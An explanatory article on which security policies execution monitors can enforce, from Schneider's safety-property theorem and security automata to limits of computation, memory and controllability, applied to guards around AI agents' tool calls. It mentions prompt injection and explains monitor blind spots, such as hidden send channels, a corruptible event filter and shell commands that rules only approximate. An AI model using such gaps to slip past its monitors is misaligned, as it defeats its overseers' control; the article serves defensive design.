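# Which security policies execution monitors can enforce, and why information flow falls outside

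## What does a monitor see, and what does it mean to enforce a policy?

An execution monitor watches one run of a program and steps in before the program does something forbidden. Operating systems use monitors to guard files and memory, and firewalls guard network traffic in the same way. Developers now also place monitors around AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the next action, such as opening a document or sending an email. The theory of what monitors can and cannot enforce starts with Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). One result of this theory is that no monitor of a single run can exactly enforce noninterference, the standard formal meaning of "no secret leaks".

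### Targets, actions and traces

A monitor observes a program called the *target*. In Schneider's account, the target can be anything from a single software module to an entire system, and its steps, called *actions*, can be as fine as memory accesses or as coarse as function calls. The monitor's designer chooses how fine the actions are. For a firewall, the target is the machine or network behind it, and an action is an attempt to pass a packet in or out.

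A monitor for an AI agent usually works at the level of the *tool call*. The language model produces a request that names a tool and its arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`, and ordinary software carries it out. The monitor intercepts the request before the software runs it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a hook through which the framework holds every tool call, passes it to a policy check, and runs the tool only after the check returns a decision. Production versions exist for the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor and for LangChain, a library for building agents. Because the hook is part of the framework and not the model, a harmful call still has to pass the check even if a *prompt injection* (text that an attacker plants in an email or web page to steer the model) causes the model to request it.

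Cloud providers build similar checks into their services. Microsoft Foundry, according to *guardscope* (2026), applies its rules when an agent calls a tool and again when the tool responds. The second check covers results, which early models of monitoring left out because they recorded only actions. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, objected that real monitors of function calls also have to return results to the program, and proposed a model in which every action has a result, even if it is empty. Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, developed this into a theory of monitors that can inspect and change both actions and results. When an agent reads a calendar, for example, the result matters most. A *trace* is therefore the sequence of actions and results in one run of the target. It can be finite, or infinite if the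 target never stops.

In Schneider's definition, a monitor has access only to the trace so far and the action the target is about to take. A compiler or theorem prover that analyzes the target's code to learn about all its possible runs is a different kind of mechanism, as is a tool that rewrites the program before running it. Similarly, the monitor for AI agents in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) is a function of intercepted events, with no access to the agent's plans or internal state.

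Even within a single run, a monitor sees only the events that somebody arranged to record. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) separates two often-confused reasons why a mechanism may fail to enforce a policy. The events that matter to the policy may never reach the mechanism, in which case no other mechanism that receives the same events will do better. Or the events may suffice but the mechanism lacks the computing power to prevent the violation, in which case a different one might succeed. *ActGov* (2026), an interceptor between an agent's language model and its tools, addresses the first problem. An argument to a tool call may be harmless if the user typed it but malicious if it came from an untrusted email, and the call alone doesn't show which. ActGov therefore records the argument's origin before applying its rules.

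### Policies and trace properties

Schneider defines a *security policy* as a predicate P on sets of traces. A target complies with the policy if P(S) is true, where S is the set of all traces the target can produce. Although a monitor observes only one trace at a time, Schneider used sets so that the definition would cover everything people usually regard as a security policy, including restrictions on information flow. He also wanted the definition to be independent of monitors, since otherwise the question of what monitors can enforce would be settled by definition.

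Many policies need less than this. A *trace property* is a policy that one can check by judging each trace separately:

P(S) = "every trace t in S satisfies p(t)",

where p is a test on a single trace. "The agent never deletes a file" is a trace property, with p(t) true when t contains no delete action.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) compare "the mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second", which is a trace property, with the same bound on the mean over all executions, which is not. Suppose a target has two traces, with response times of 0.2 and 1.4 seconds. The overall mean is 0.8 seconds, so the target complies with the second policy. Removing the fast trace raises the mean to 1.4 seconds, so the smaller target violates the policy. This cannot happen with a trace property, because if every trace in S passes the test p, then every trace in a subset of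 S passes it too. Clarkson and Schneider call any policy on sets of traces a *hyperproperty*, whether or not it reduces to a test on single traces.

### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* is a trace property whose every violation shows up in some finite beginning of the trace that no continuation can repair. That beginning is a *bad prefix*. In symbols, p is a safety property if

whenever p(t) is false, t has a finite prefix t′ such that p(u) is false for every trace u that begins with t′.

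Clarkson and Schneider's example of a safety property is "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file". Once a trace contains a file read and a later network write, nothing the target does can undo the violation. A monitor can watch for that write with very simple machinery, such as the state machines Schneider calls security automata. "Safety" is a technical term here and does not refer to harm, so a ban on emails with more than three exclamation marks and a ban on wiring money to strangers are both safety properties.

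With a *liveness property*, by contrast, every finite trace has some continuation that complies. Informally, safety forbids a "bad thing" and liveness requires a "good thing", a distinction that *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made precise. Guaranteed service, where every request eventually gets a response, is a liveness property. No finite trace proves a violation, because the response may still come however long a request has been waiting. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property. If every request must get a response within ten steps, a request followed by ten steps without a response is a bad prefix.

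Many trace properties are neither safety nor liveness, but Alpern and Schneider proved that each is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, the requirement that a program finish with the right answer combines "it never finishes with a wrong answer", which is safety, with "it finishes", which is liveness.

### Sound and transparent enforcement

What a monitor has to achieve in order to *enforce* a policy is less obvious than it looks. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, work with two requirements. A mechanism is *sound* if every target that runs under it complies with the policy. It is *transparent* if it leaves compliant behavior unchanged. Ngo, Massacci and colleagues (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs*, call roughly the same pair "secure"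 and "precise". For a trace property, write M(t) for the trace that actually takes effect when the target attempts t under monitor M. Then

- M is sound if p(M(t)) is true for every t;
- M is transparent if M(t) = t whenever p(t) is true.

Ligatti and colleagues also consider a looser version of the second condition, in which M(t) only has to be equivalent to t in a sense the system's designer fixes in advance.

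Suppose the policy is that an assistant must not email anyone outside the company. A monitor that blocks every action is sound, because a target that does nothing sends no outside email. But it makes the assistant useless, and it violates transparency the first time it stops a message to a colleague. A monitor that allows everything is transparent for every policy, but it is sound only for policies that no target could violate. Blocking everything is not always sound either. Under guaranteed service, a monitor that lets requests in but blocks all responses causes a violation.

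Schneider also notes that if one policy implies another, a monitor for the stronger policy soundly enforces the weaker one, but it may forbid traces that the weaker policy permits, and in the limiting case it forbids all of them. The same problem arises in practice when a monitor depends on a fallible judge, such as a classifier that estimates whether an email contains personal data. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies how to calibrate such a judge to certify a bound on the risk of missed violations, and warns that the certified rule may block everything. Ray therefore also measures the probability that the monitor alters a compliant action.

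Ligatti and colleagues apply the phrase "compliant behavior" to traces, while Ngo and colleagues apply it to programs. The two readings agree when the policy is a trace property and the monitor observes only the trace, because any compliant trace could have come from a target whose traces all comply. For other policies, a single trace is neither compliant nor in violation, so only the reading about programs makes sense. Transparency then means that the monitor changes nothing in any target whose whole set of traces satisfies P.

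### High data, low data and noninterference

Policies about secrets distinguish *high* data, which is secret, from *low* data and outputs, which are visible to the observer who must not learn the secret. *Noninterference* is the policy that low outputs do not depend on high inputs. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) as a requirement on users sharing a computer, that what one group does with certain commands has no effect on what another group can see.

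This requires more than access control and firewalls provide. As Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, access control determines which programs may open a file but doesn't restrict what they do with its contents afterwards. Similarly, traffic that a firewall permits may still reveal a secret. Sabelfeld and Myers add that any claim of confidentiality depends on a model of what the observer can see. A program that sends nothing revealing may still leak a secret through its running time or power consumption.

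### The calendar assistant

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant whose user asks it to find a time for a team meeting. The user allows it to share which slots are free, but not to let the *reason* for a busy slot, such as a confidential interview, affect what it offers. The paper describes the guards that developers deploy around such agents as execution monitors of single runs, in Schneider's sense.

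A smaller version of this assistant is enough to work with. It reads one private calendar entry, which holds a secret bit h. Say that h = 1 if Monday's busy slot is a confidential interview and h = 0 if it is an ordinary meeting. It then emails an outsider one of two messages:

- m0: "Tuesday works"
- m1: "Wednesday works"

Both days are free whatever the value of h. The bit h is high and the email is low. The outsider sees only the text of the email, not how long it took to arrive. The monitor observes the whole trace, including the value of h that the read returns.

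Three agents are candidates for the job. Agent A always sends m0. Agent B sends m0 when h = 0 and m1 when h = 1. Agent C always sends m1. All three read the entry first, whether or not they use it, and none acts at random. Only h varies from run to run, so each agent has exactly two traces. In the table, "read → 0" means that the agent read the entry and got 0.

| Agent | Trace when h = 0 | Trace when h = 1 |
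|---|---|---|
| A | read → 0, send m0 | read → 1, send m0 |
| B | read → 0, send m0 | read → 1, send m1 |
| C | read → 0, send m1 | read → 1, send m1 |

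## Which policies can a monitor enforce if it can only stop the run?

The simplest monitor can respond to a forbidden action only by ending the run before the action takes effect. Schneider's theorem is about monitors of this kind, which include most of the hardware and operating-system mechanisms that researchers had described by 2000. Schneider found three conditions that a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it exactly. Together, these conditions make the policy a safety property.

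### The three conditions

Let p(t) be true if the monitor lets the trace t run to its end without stopping it. The first condition is that the policy is a trace property with p as its test:

(1) P(S) is true exactly when p(t) is true for every trace t in S.

Schneider derives condition (1) from the fact that a monitor has access only to the current run. The condition also follows from soundness and transparency. If a target complies with the policy, a transparent monitor never stops it, so all its traces pass p. Conversely, if all of a target's traces pass p, the monitor never stops it, so the target produces the same traces with the monitor as without it. Because the monitor is sound, those traces comply. A bound on the mean response time over all runs fails condition (1). So does noninterference, because whether an email depends on a secret is determined by what the target would have sent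 in other runs.

The second condition reflects the lack of information about the future. If the monitor stops a finite trace t′ before its end, it also stops every longer trace that begins with t′, because the two are identical up to the point where it steps in. In symbols, with t′u for the trace t′ followed by u,

(2) if p(t′) is false for a finite trace t′, then p(t′u) is false for every u.

Policies with this feature are *prefix-closed*, meaning that every beginning of a compliant trace is also compliant. This rules out, for example, a policy from *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) that accepts the trace "request, completion" but rejects "request" alone. If the monitor allows the request, the target may halt right afterwards, and the run violates the policy. If the monitor blocks the request, it interferes with targets that would have completed it. Nothing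 in the trace so far shows which kind of target is running.

In the lecture slides *Enforceability Theory*, Hamlen states prefix closure one event at a time. If a trace passes the test, so does the same trace without its last event. Hamlen adds that the empty trace must pass. If it failed, condition (2) would make every other trace fail too, and the policy would forbid even a target that does nothing.

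The third condition concerns infinite traces. A monitor that stops a run has to do so at some particular step. Writing t[..i] for the first i steps of t,

(3) if p(t) is false, then p(t[..i]) is false for some i.

The policy "the agent eventually halts" fails condition (3). Every finite trace satisfies it, so condition (2) holds. An infinite trace violates it by running forever, so the violation has not occurred at any finite step. Guaranteed service passes condition (3) but fails condition (2). A run that ends with an unanswered request violates the policy, but the same run continued with a response can satisfy it.

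### Why the conditions add up to safety

Suppose a policy meets all three conditions and some trace t violates it. By condition (3), t has a finite prefix t′ that fails the test. By condition (2), every continuation of t′ also fails, so t′ is a bad prefix. Since t was an arbitrary violation, the policy is a safety property. Therefore no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property, which is Schneider's theorem.

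The conditions also describe safety properties exactly. If a trace t violates a safety property p, it has a bad prefix t′, and every trace that begins with t′ violates p. This includes t′ itself, which gives condition (3). If t is finite, every continuation of t also begins with t′ and so violates p, which gives condition (2).

This equivalence relies on counting finite traces as traces. Alpern and Schneider's original definition of safety covered only infinite ones, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) shows that the difference matters. Consider the policy "the run starts with a login and never ends". Among infinite traces it is a safety property, because every violation starts with a wrong action that nothing later can correct. It is no longer a safety property once finite traces count, because the empty trace violates the policy but can be extended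 into an endless run that starts with a login. A monitor has seen only a finite trace whenever it makes a decision, so the definition that includes finite traces is the relevant one.

Schneider's later slides, *Science of Security*, list three policies that a monitor can enforce and three that it cannot. The conditions explain why each policy is or is not enforceable.

| Policy | Enforceable? | Reason |
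|---|---|---|
| Only Alice can read file F | Yes | A bad prefix ends with someone else's read |
| No message after reading file F | Yes | A bad prefix ends with the message |
| Requests are processed in order of arrival | Yes | A bad prefix ends with a request that jumps the queue |
| Every request is serviced | No | Fails condition (2) |
| The value of x is not correlated with the value of y | No | Fails condition (1) |
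| The average execution time is 3 seconds | No | Fails condition (1), if the average is over runs |

*AgentLTL* (2026) describes a framework that checks an AI agent's tool calls against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "eventually". The framework enforces a rule during the run if the rule has a bad prefix. A rule such as "the agent eventually calls tool D" has none, so the framework checks it after the run. This criterion is looser than safety because it requires only that some violation have a bad prefix, while safety requires that every violation have one. "Never delete a file, and eventually write a report" meets only the looser criterion, since a monitor can stop the deletion but can't make the agent write the report.

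### Security automata

A safety property comes with a set of bad prefixes, and the monitor needs a way to notice when the run is about to complete one. Schneider's device for this is the *security automaton*, a state machine with four parts:

- a countable set Q of states,
- a set Q₀ of initial states, contained in Q,
- a countable set I of input symbols, which stand for the target's steps,
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and an input symbol and gives the set of states the automaton may move to.

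The set δ(q, s) may contain several states, or none. The automaton therefore keeps track of a set of current states, which starts as Q₀. When it reads a symbol s, it replaces the current set with the union of δ(q, s) over all q in that set. If the union is empty, the automaton rejects the input. Otherwise it reads the next symbol.

A security automaton accepts a trace if it has a transition to take at every step. Unlike the finite automata in introductory textbooks, it has no special accepting states, and it may have infinitely many states. Its acceptance rule works for both finite and infinite traces. The rule also guarantees prefix closure, because an automaton that can process a whole trace can process every prefix of it.

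To enforce the policy, the monitor simulates the automaton alongside the target. Each step the target is about to take produces an input symbol. If the automaton has a transition for that symbol, the monitor lets the step happen and updates the state. Otherwise, the monitor ends the run.

Schneider considered a milder alternative to ending the run, in which the monitor refuses the step, notifies the target and lets it try something else. Basin and colleagues describe the same exchange as a permit-or-deny message, which is also how many tool-call hooks for agents work. Schneider found that adding this option doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable policies. Requiring monitors to use it instead of ending the run would shrink the class. Suppose a request must get a response within ten steps, nine steps have passed without one, and the target has no response ready. Any step the target can take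 would violate the policy, so the monitor has to end the run.

### No sending after a file read

Schneider's first example is a policy for *mobile code*, meaning programs that a computer downloads and runs, such as Java applets. It forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. The automaton has two states, `nfr` for "no file read yet" and `fr` for "file read", and starts in `nfr`. It has three transitions, which Schneider writes as conditions with updates:

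- in state `nfr`, if the step is not a FileRead, stay in `nfr`;
- in state `nfr`, if the step is a FileRead, move to `fr`;
- in state `fr`, if the step is not a Send, stay in `fr`.

The policy is enforced because state `fr` has no transition for a Send. For example, a target might send a message, read a file and then save a draft.

| Attempted action | State before | Transition | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
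| send | `nfr` | not a FileRead | `nfr` |
| read | `nfr` | FileRead | `fr` |
| save | `fr` | not a Send | `fr` |

The automaton accepts this trace, and the monitor never steps in. Now suppose a target attempts the same three actions in a different order.

| Attempted action | State before | Transition | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | `nfr` | FileRead | `fr` |
| save | `fr` | not a Send | `fr` |
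| send | `fr` | none | run ends |

The monitor stops the run before "send", so the trace that takes effect is "read, save" and the bad prefix "read, save, send" never occurs. A rule applied to each action separately could not distinguish the two runs. For this reason, *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for the add-on skills that extend AI agents, keeps the form of an access-control rule but applies it to the whole execution.

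The automaton has no transition from `fr` back to `nfr`, so after a single read the target cannot send for the rest of the run. If reading a calendar entry counts as a FileRead, the calendar assistant cannot send its email, whether or not the email depends on the secret.

The automaton enforces the intended policy only if FileRead and Send are defined correctly. Schneider points out that a target may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the definition of Send has to include them all. For an AI agent with access to a command line, this would include any command that uploads data. A single action can also satisfy both definitions, such as a tool call that attaches a file and emails it. In state `nfr`, the automaton treats this call as a FileRead, moves to `fr` and lets it through, because the policy forbids a send *after* a read and here the two are simultaneous.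 The designer can fix this by splitting the tool call into two actions or by adding a rule against the combined one.

Running the automaton need not add much overhead. In `nfr` only a read changes the state, and in `fr` only a send needs checking. Schneider notes that the monitor can skip every step that would leave the state unchanged, and that memory-protection hardware works this way, interrupting the program only for accesses that need a check. However, the filter that decides which steps to skip must be trusted, because a target that corrupts it can keep forbidden steps from reaching the monitor.

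### Access control

For many policies, two states aren't enough, and the automaton's state needs more structure. Schneider's second example is a model of access control that Butler Lampson introduced in the 1970s. It has *principals*, such as users and programs, and *objects*, such as files. The automaton's state consists of the current set of principals, the current set of objects, and a set A of triples (p, o, r), each meaning that principal p has right r to object o.

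The transitions allow a principal to perform an operation on an object only if A contains the right that the operation requires. A principal may grant or remove rights to an object only if it has a special *control* right over that object. Principals may also create principals and objects, and the creator receives the control right over whatever it creates. Deleting a principal or object also requires the control right over it.

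Suppose Ana has the control right over a report, and Ben has no rights to it. The target attempts the following steps:

1. Ana grants Ben the right to read the report. The automaton adds (Ben, report, read) to A.
2. Ben reads the report. The triple is in A, so the monitor allows the step.
3. Ana removes Ben's right. The automaton deletes the triple.
4. Ben tries to read the report again. The automaton has no transition, and the monitor ends the run.

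In steps 2 and 4, the same person performs the same operation on the same file, but the state differs. The state summarizes the part of the history that matters. Every violation ends with an operation that the current rights don't allow, so the policy is a safety property however often the rights change. Some designers separate changes to the rights from ordinary accesses. Schneider's automaton handles both as input symbols, and he argues that forcing the distinction has no value.

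### Payment and service

Schneider's third example comes from electronic commerce. A customer C pays for a service, written pay(C), and the provider then delivers it, written serve(C). Once a customer has paid, the policy forbids the provider from doing anything else until it has served that customer.

An automaton for this policy can have one idle state and, for each customer C, a state "owes C". A payment by C moves the automaton from idle to "owes C", and any other action leaves it idle. The only transition from "owes C" is for serve(C), which leads back to idle. If Ann pays and the provider then tries to restock its shelves, the trace "pay(Ann), restock" is a bad prefix, so the monitor ends the run before the restocking.

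The policy does not require that Ann ever receive her service. The trace consisting of pay(Ann) alone complies, because a provider that halts after taking the money has not done anything else. A customer would prefer a policy under which payment guarantees service, but Schneider shows that this is not a safety property. Like guaranteed service, it fails condition (2), because "pay(Ann), serve(Ann)" complies and its beginning "pay(Ann)" does not. Stopping the run after payment would leave a trace that the policy forbids.

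A monitor can enforce a deadline such as "no more than ten steps pass between payment and service" by stopping the run before the eleventh step. But a run that halts after the payment also satisfies this policy, even though the service is never provided. A monitor that can only stop the target can therefore limit what the provider does after the payment, but it cannot make the provider deliver the service.

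Changing the required order of events sometimes makes a policy enforceable. "Nobody pays before receiving the service" is a safety property, because its bad prefixes end with a premature payment. It guarantees that no customer pays for nothing, although the provider bears the risk of not being paid. *Execution Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides, includes a record-keeping policy that a program must copy every public output to a secret channel. If the copy may come after the output, the policy fails condition (2), since a run can halt between the two. A monitor can enforce the policy if the copy has to come first, because it can stop the run before any output that hasn't been copied. An agent that must log its emails should therefore log each one before sending it.

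### Combining monitors

Real systems have many policies at once. Schneider's theorem implies that several monitors of this kind, running together, enforce the conjunction of their policies. Suppose one monitor enforces "no send after a file read" and a second enforces "at most three emails". A step takes effect only if both monitors allow it, so a trace runs to its end exactly when it satisfies both policies.

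The monitors don't interfere with each other because their policies are prefix-closed, meaning that every beginning of a compliant trace also complies. When the first monitor ends a run, the second has already allowed everything up to that point, so the shortened trace still satisfies its policy. This would fail for guaranteed service, where ending a run early can itself violate the policy.

The conjunction is also a safety property, since a trace that violates it violates at least one of the two policies and so contains a bad prefix for that policy. A single automaton can also enforce both policies. Each of its states pairs one state from each original automaton, and it rejects a trace as soon as either of them would. In the example, the state records whether the target has read a file and how many emails the target has sent.

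Schneider recommends writing a system's policy as a collection of small ones because small policies are easier to understand and different parts of the system can enforce them. If all the events that matter to a policy occur in one component, that component can run the policy's automaton itself, and enforcement requires trusting only that component. For example, a mail server can count emails without help, but to enforce "no send after a file read" it has to be told about the reads.

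Combining reasonable policies can produce a useless one. "No action before a login" and "no logins" are each reasonable safety properties in some setting, but together they allow only the run in which nothing happens.

### Enforcing a stronger policy

If no monitor can enforce a policy exactly, its designer can enforce a stronger safety property instead, but the monitor will then stop some runs that comply with the original policy.

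To guarantee service after payment, a monitor that can only stop the run must also stop some compliant runs, and it is possible to work out which ones. The monitor's own policy must be prefix-closed, so it can allow a trace only if every beginning of that trace complies with the original policy. Basin and colleagues call the set of finite traces that meet this condition the *truncation* of the original policy, and it is the largest prefix-closed subset of that policy. Any trace in which Ann pays has a beginning that ends with her payment, before she has received anything, and that beginning violates the policy. The truncation therefore contains no traces with payments. The most permissive monitor that soundly enforces "payment guarantees service" by stopping the run stops every payment, including those of customers whom the provider would have served.

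To ensure that every request gets a response, a designer could have the monitor allow a request only after the target has prepared its response, if the system permits that order. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce some stronger policy, so their practical usefulness depends on how many harmless runs that policy blocks.

### An upper bound

The theorem shows that no monitor can enforce a policy outside the class of safety properties by stopping the run. It doesn't show that a monitor can enforce every safety property this way. Schneider's paper gives a time limit as an exception, because the time runs out whether or not the monitor stops the target. Basin and colleagues describe his conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and Hamlen and colleagues also treat the class as an upper bound on the enforceable policies.

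Results about AI agents have the same form. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) equates its monitors' policies with Schneider's safety properties and adds that an exact monitor exists only if a computer can decide which finite traces are forbidden. Ray's result for gates that check an agent's tool calls has a similar requirement. As *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) summarizes it, a deterministic gate can enforce a non-empty safety property if and only if it can recognize the finite traces that are still compliant.

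## How do computation, memory and lack of control narrow that class?

To enforce a safety property, a monitor must recognize the action that would complete a bad prefix and stop that action from taking effect. For some safety properties, no algorithm can recognize the action. For others, recognizing it requires information about the past that the monitor has not kept. A monitor also cannot stop some actions, even if it recognizes them.

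### Deciding whether a prefix is bad

The policy "the agent never submits a script that would run forever" is a safety property, because every violation has a bad prefix that ends with the submission of such a script. But a monitor that enforced it exactly would have to determine whether each script halts, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm solves it. If the policy instead forbids scripts that would run for more than 1,000 steps, a monitor can enforce it by simulating each script for up to 1,000 steps before allowing it.

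Schneider's three conditions don't exclude the original policy. Viswanathan, in *Foundations for the run-time analysis of software systems*, a University of Pennsylvania thesis from 2000, added a fourth, which Schneider had left implicit:

(4) an algorithm can decide p(t) for every finite trace t.

The four conditions together describe the *co-recursively enumerable* policies, a class from computability theory. A policy is in this class if some procedure, given the code of any program, halts when the program violates the policy and runs forever when it complies, so the procedure can never confirm compliance.

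Viswanathan proved this result, and Hamlen and colleagues proved it again in a model where the first event of every trace contains the target's code. The monitor then has more information than Schneider allowed, but it must still reach each decision in finite time.

One half of the proof uses the four conditions to build a procedure that generates the finite prefixes of the program's possible traces one after another and applies p to each. If the program violates the policy, one of its traces fails p by condition (1), and a finite prefix of that trace fails by condition (3), so the procedure finds that prefix and halts. If the program complies, all its traces pass, and so do their prefixes by condition (2), so the procedure never halts.

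The other half starts from a procedure V that halts on exactly the programs that violate the policy. For a trace t of n steps, let p(t) be true if V has not halted within n steps when run on the code at the start of t. For an infinite trace, let p(t) be true if V never halts on that code.

- Condition (1) holds because V halts on exactly the violating programs.
- Condition (2) holds because a procedure that has halted within n steps has also halted within any larger number.
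- Condition (3) holds because V, if it halts at all, does so after finitely many steps.
- Condition (4) holds because an algorithm can run V for n steps and look.

A monitor that used this test would stop a bad program when V happened to finish, which could be long after the damage.

### Comparison with static analysis

A *static analysis* accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and must do so in finite time. It can therefore enforce exactly the policies that an algorithm can decide from the code. One example is "the program halts within 100 steps". A program can read at most 100 input symbols in 100 steps, so the analysis can simulate it on every input of that length. A monitor with access to the code could also enforce any such policy by running the analysis as soon as the program loads.

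Some policies that a monitor can enforce can't be decided by static analysis. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that a program never writes to the boot sector of a disk, which they model as storage cells 0 to 511. A monitor enforces this by checking the address of each write and stopping the program before a forbidden one. A static analysis would have to determine in advance whether the program ever reaches such a write. For any program q, we can easily construct another program that simulates q elsewhere in storage and writes to cell 0 if q halts. An analysis that decided the boot-sector policy would therefore also solve the halting problem. The monitor avoids this problem because it only checks writes that are about to happen.

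In practice, a static analysis can enforce a stronger policy and reject some harmless programs. Unlike a monitor, it does not slow the program down, and it finds violations before the program runs, whereas a monitor may have to undo a half-finished computation. Hamlen and colleagues add that the comparison assumes the analysis and the monitor have the same information. An analysis of source code may enforce policies that a monitor of the compiled program cannot, because compilation can erase details needed to enforce them.

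### When the monitor's intervention is itself a violation

Hamlen and colleagues showed in 2006 that even with Viswanathan's condition, which had seemed to complete the description, the class is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. This is because its four conditions describe the target's traces but not what the monitor does to them.

In their model, the end of a run is an event like any other. The policy "the program never ends" then meets all four conditions, since an algorithm can check whether a finite trace contains the end event. But a monitor that intervenes by ending the run causes the event that the policy forbids. A policy that requires an action before the program ends, such as logging out, has the same problem if the monitor cannot perform that action itself.

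Ray avoids this difficulty for tool calls by assuming that a blocked call has no external effect, so blocking never completes a bad prefix. The assumption leaves out the delay a block causes and any retries that follow.

An intervention can also come too late. In the main example of Hamlen and colleagues, a trusted service lends a resource to untrusted programs. Once a program has the resource, the service can neither take it back nor halt the program. A program can announce that it has finished, and the service may then lend the resource to another program. The policy is that no program uses the resource after announcing its release. A violation could go as follows:

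1. Program A announces the release.
2. The service lends the resource to program B.
3. Program A uses the resource again.

To prevent this, the monitor must suppress the announcement in step 1 whenever A might use the resource later. That requires a *predictive test*, which rejects a trace if any continuation of the run includes a later use. No algorithm can decide this test, again because of the halting problem. A *historical test*, which rejects a trace only if a use has already followed a release, is easy to decide.

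Both tests define the same policy on programs. If a program can use the resource after a release, one of its traces fails the historical test, and if it can't, all its traces pass both tests. The historical test therefore puts the policy in Viswanathan's class. But a monitor that uses the historical test detects no violation until step 3, when B already has the resource and nobody can stop A.

Hamlen and colleagues conclude that the policy has to hold for the program and the monitor together. Their corrected class contains the co-recursively enumerable policies that a mechanism could also enforce by rewriting programs before they run. A monitor can prevent every violation of these policies without stopping a compliant program.

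### Limited memory

Schneider's security automata may have infinitely many states, but real monitors have finite memory. Schneider gives the example of a safety property that requires the variable x to equal, at each step, the sum of all its earlier values. The monitor has to store that sum, which can grow without bound. He did not consider this a practical limitation, because the policies that real systems enforce need only modest storage.

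*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) examines how much a monitor can do with less information. Its *shallow-history* monitor records the set of actions it has allowed, but not their order or how often each occurred. Fong places no limit on the monitor's computing power, so any loss of enforceable policies is due to its limited memory alone.

Such a monitor can enforce "no send after a file read", because it only needs to check whether the set contains a read. It can also enforce the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's data may not see a competitor's. A third enforceable policy classifies programs by what they do, so a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files.

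It cannot enforce every policy that depends on order. Fong proves this with four abstract actions a, b, c and d and a policy that allows only the runs abcd and badc, along with their beginnings. For example, a and b could be requests by Ann and Ben, and c and d the corresponding services, so that both runs serve Ann and Ben in the order they asked.

| Requests so far | Set in memory | Allowed next |
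|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Ben | {a, b} | c (serve Ann) |
| Ben, then Ann | {a, b} | d (serve Ben) |

A monitor that leaves both compliant runs alone must allow c in one case and d in the other. Because the set in memory is the same, the monitor allows both c and d in both cases, and Ben can be served first even though Ann asked first. A security automaton can enforce this policy because it can use different states for the two orders. A shallow-history monitor also cannot count. If all emails count as the same action, the set is the same after one email as after three, so the monitor cannot enforce "at most three emails".

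Fong compares this with *stack inspection*, a mechanism in the Java virtual machine that bases its decisions on which functions are currently running. Neither mechanism is more powerful than the other. Stack inspection cannot enforce "no send after a file read", because a function that reads a file disappears from the stack when it returns. But it can enforce "no send while the file-reading function is running", which a shallow-history monitor cannot, because starting that function again after it has returned adds nothing new to the set.

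These results depend on what counts as an action. Fong points out that if every action includes its position in the run, the set of past actions also records their order, so a shallow-history monitor can enforce everything that a security automaton can. For the same reason, a log of tool calls with exact timestamps preserves their order even if the monitor stores it as an unordered set.

### Actions the monitor cannot prevent

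Even a monitor with unlimited memory and an easy check may be unable to prevent a violation. Schneider's example is *real-time availability*, the policy that no user has to wait more than a fixed time for a resource, say 30 seconds. Like other deadlines, it is a safety property. To enforce it, the automaton has to read the time, so every advance of the clock is one of its input symbols. The monitor can end the run at 30 seconds, but the clock continues and the user is still waiting at 31. If the limit is 30 execution steps instead, ending the run prevents the next step, so the policy becomes enforceable.

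Basin and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory. They divide actions into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can detect but not prevent. Clock ticks and system failures are only observable. In the two policies they compare, logins, requests and deliveries are controllable.

| Policy | Shortest bad prefix ends with | Enforceable? |
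|---|---|---|
| No login within 3 time units after a failure | a login | Yes |
| A delivery within 3 time units after each request | a clock tick | No |

To enforce the login rule, the monitor waits for a failure and then refuses logins until enough ticks have passed. Under the delivery rule, a request followed by three ticks still complies, so a transparent monitor must allow it. The fourth tick then violates the policy, and the monitor can only record the violation.

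The theorem of Basin and colleagues gives conditions that are sufficient as well as necessary. Provided that an algorithm can decide which finite traces are possible at all, a monitor can enforce a trace property exactly when

- every violating trace, finite or infinite, has a bad prefix that does not end with an only observable action,
- an algorithm can decide which finite traces are beginnings of possible compliant traces, and
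- the empty trace complies.

The condition on bad prefixes ensures that the monitor never has to stop a clock tick. The theorem also explains the lending example. The service can observe A using the resource but cannot prevent it, so "release, use" is a bad prefix that ends with an only-observable action.

Determining whether a policy meets these conditions can be hard. Basin and colleagues give an algorithm for policies written as finite-state automata and show that this case is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They also prove that no algorithm can decide the question for all policies written as automata with a stack.

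A monitor's design also affects which actions it can prevent. *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* (Kannan, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for Java programs that sends its observations to a separate monitor and lets the program continue while the monitor checks them. This reduces delays, but an action may take effect before the monitor has checked it. If the monitor relies on the timestamps of incoming observations, it detects a missed deadline only when a later observation arrives, and never detects it if none arrives.

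### A tool call with a hidden effect

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that where a monitor intercepts an agent's actions determines which operations it can see and which effects it can block. *Tether* (2026), on policy engines for agents, has a rule against uploading a copy of `data/servers.csv` unless the agent has since rewritten the copy. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the rule can refer to those actions directly. If it has only a general shell tool, each event is a command string, and the rule can only approximate what its designer intended.

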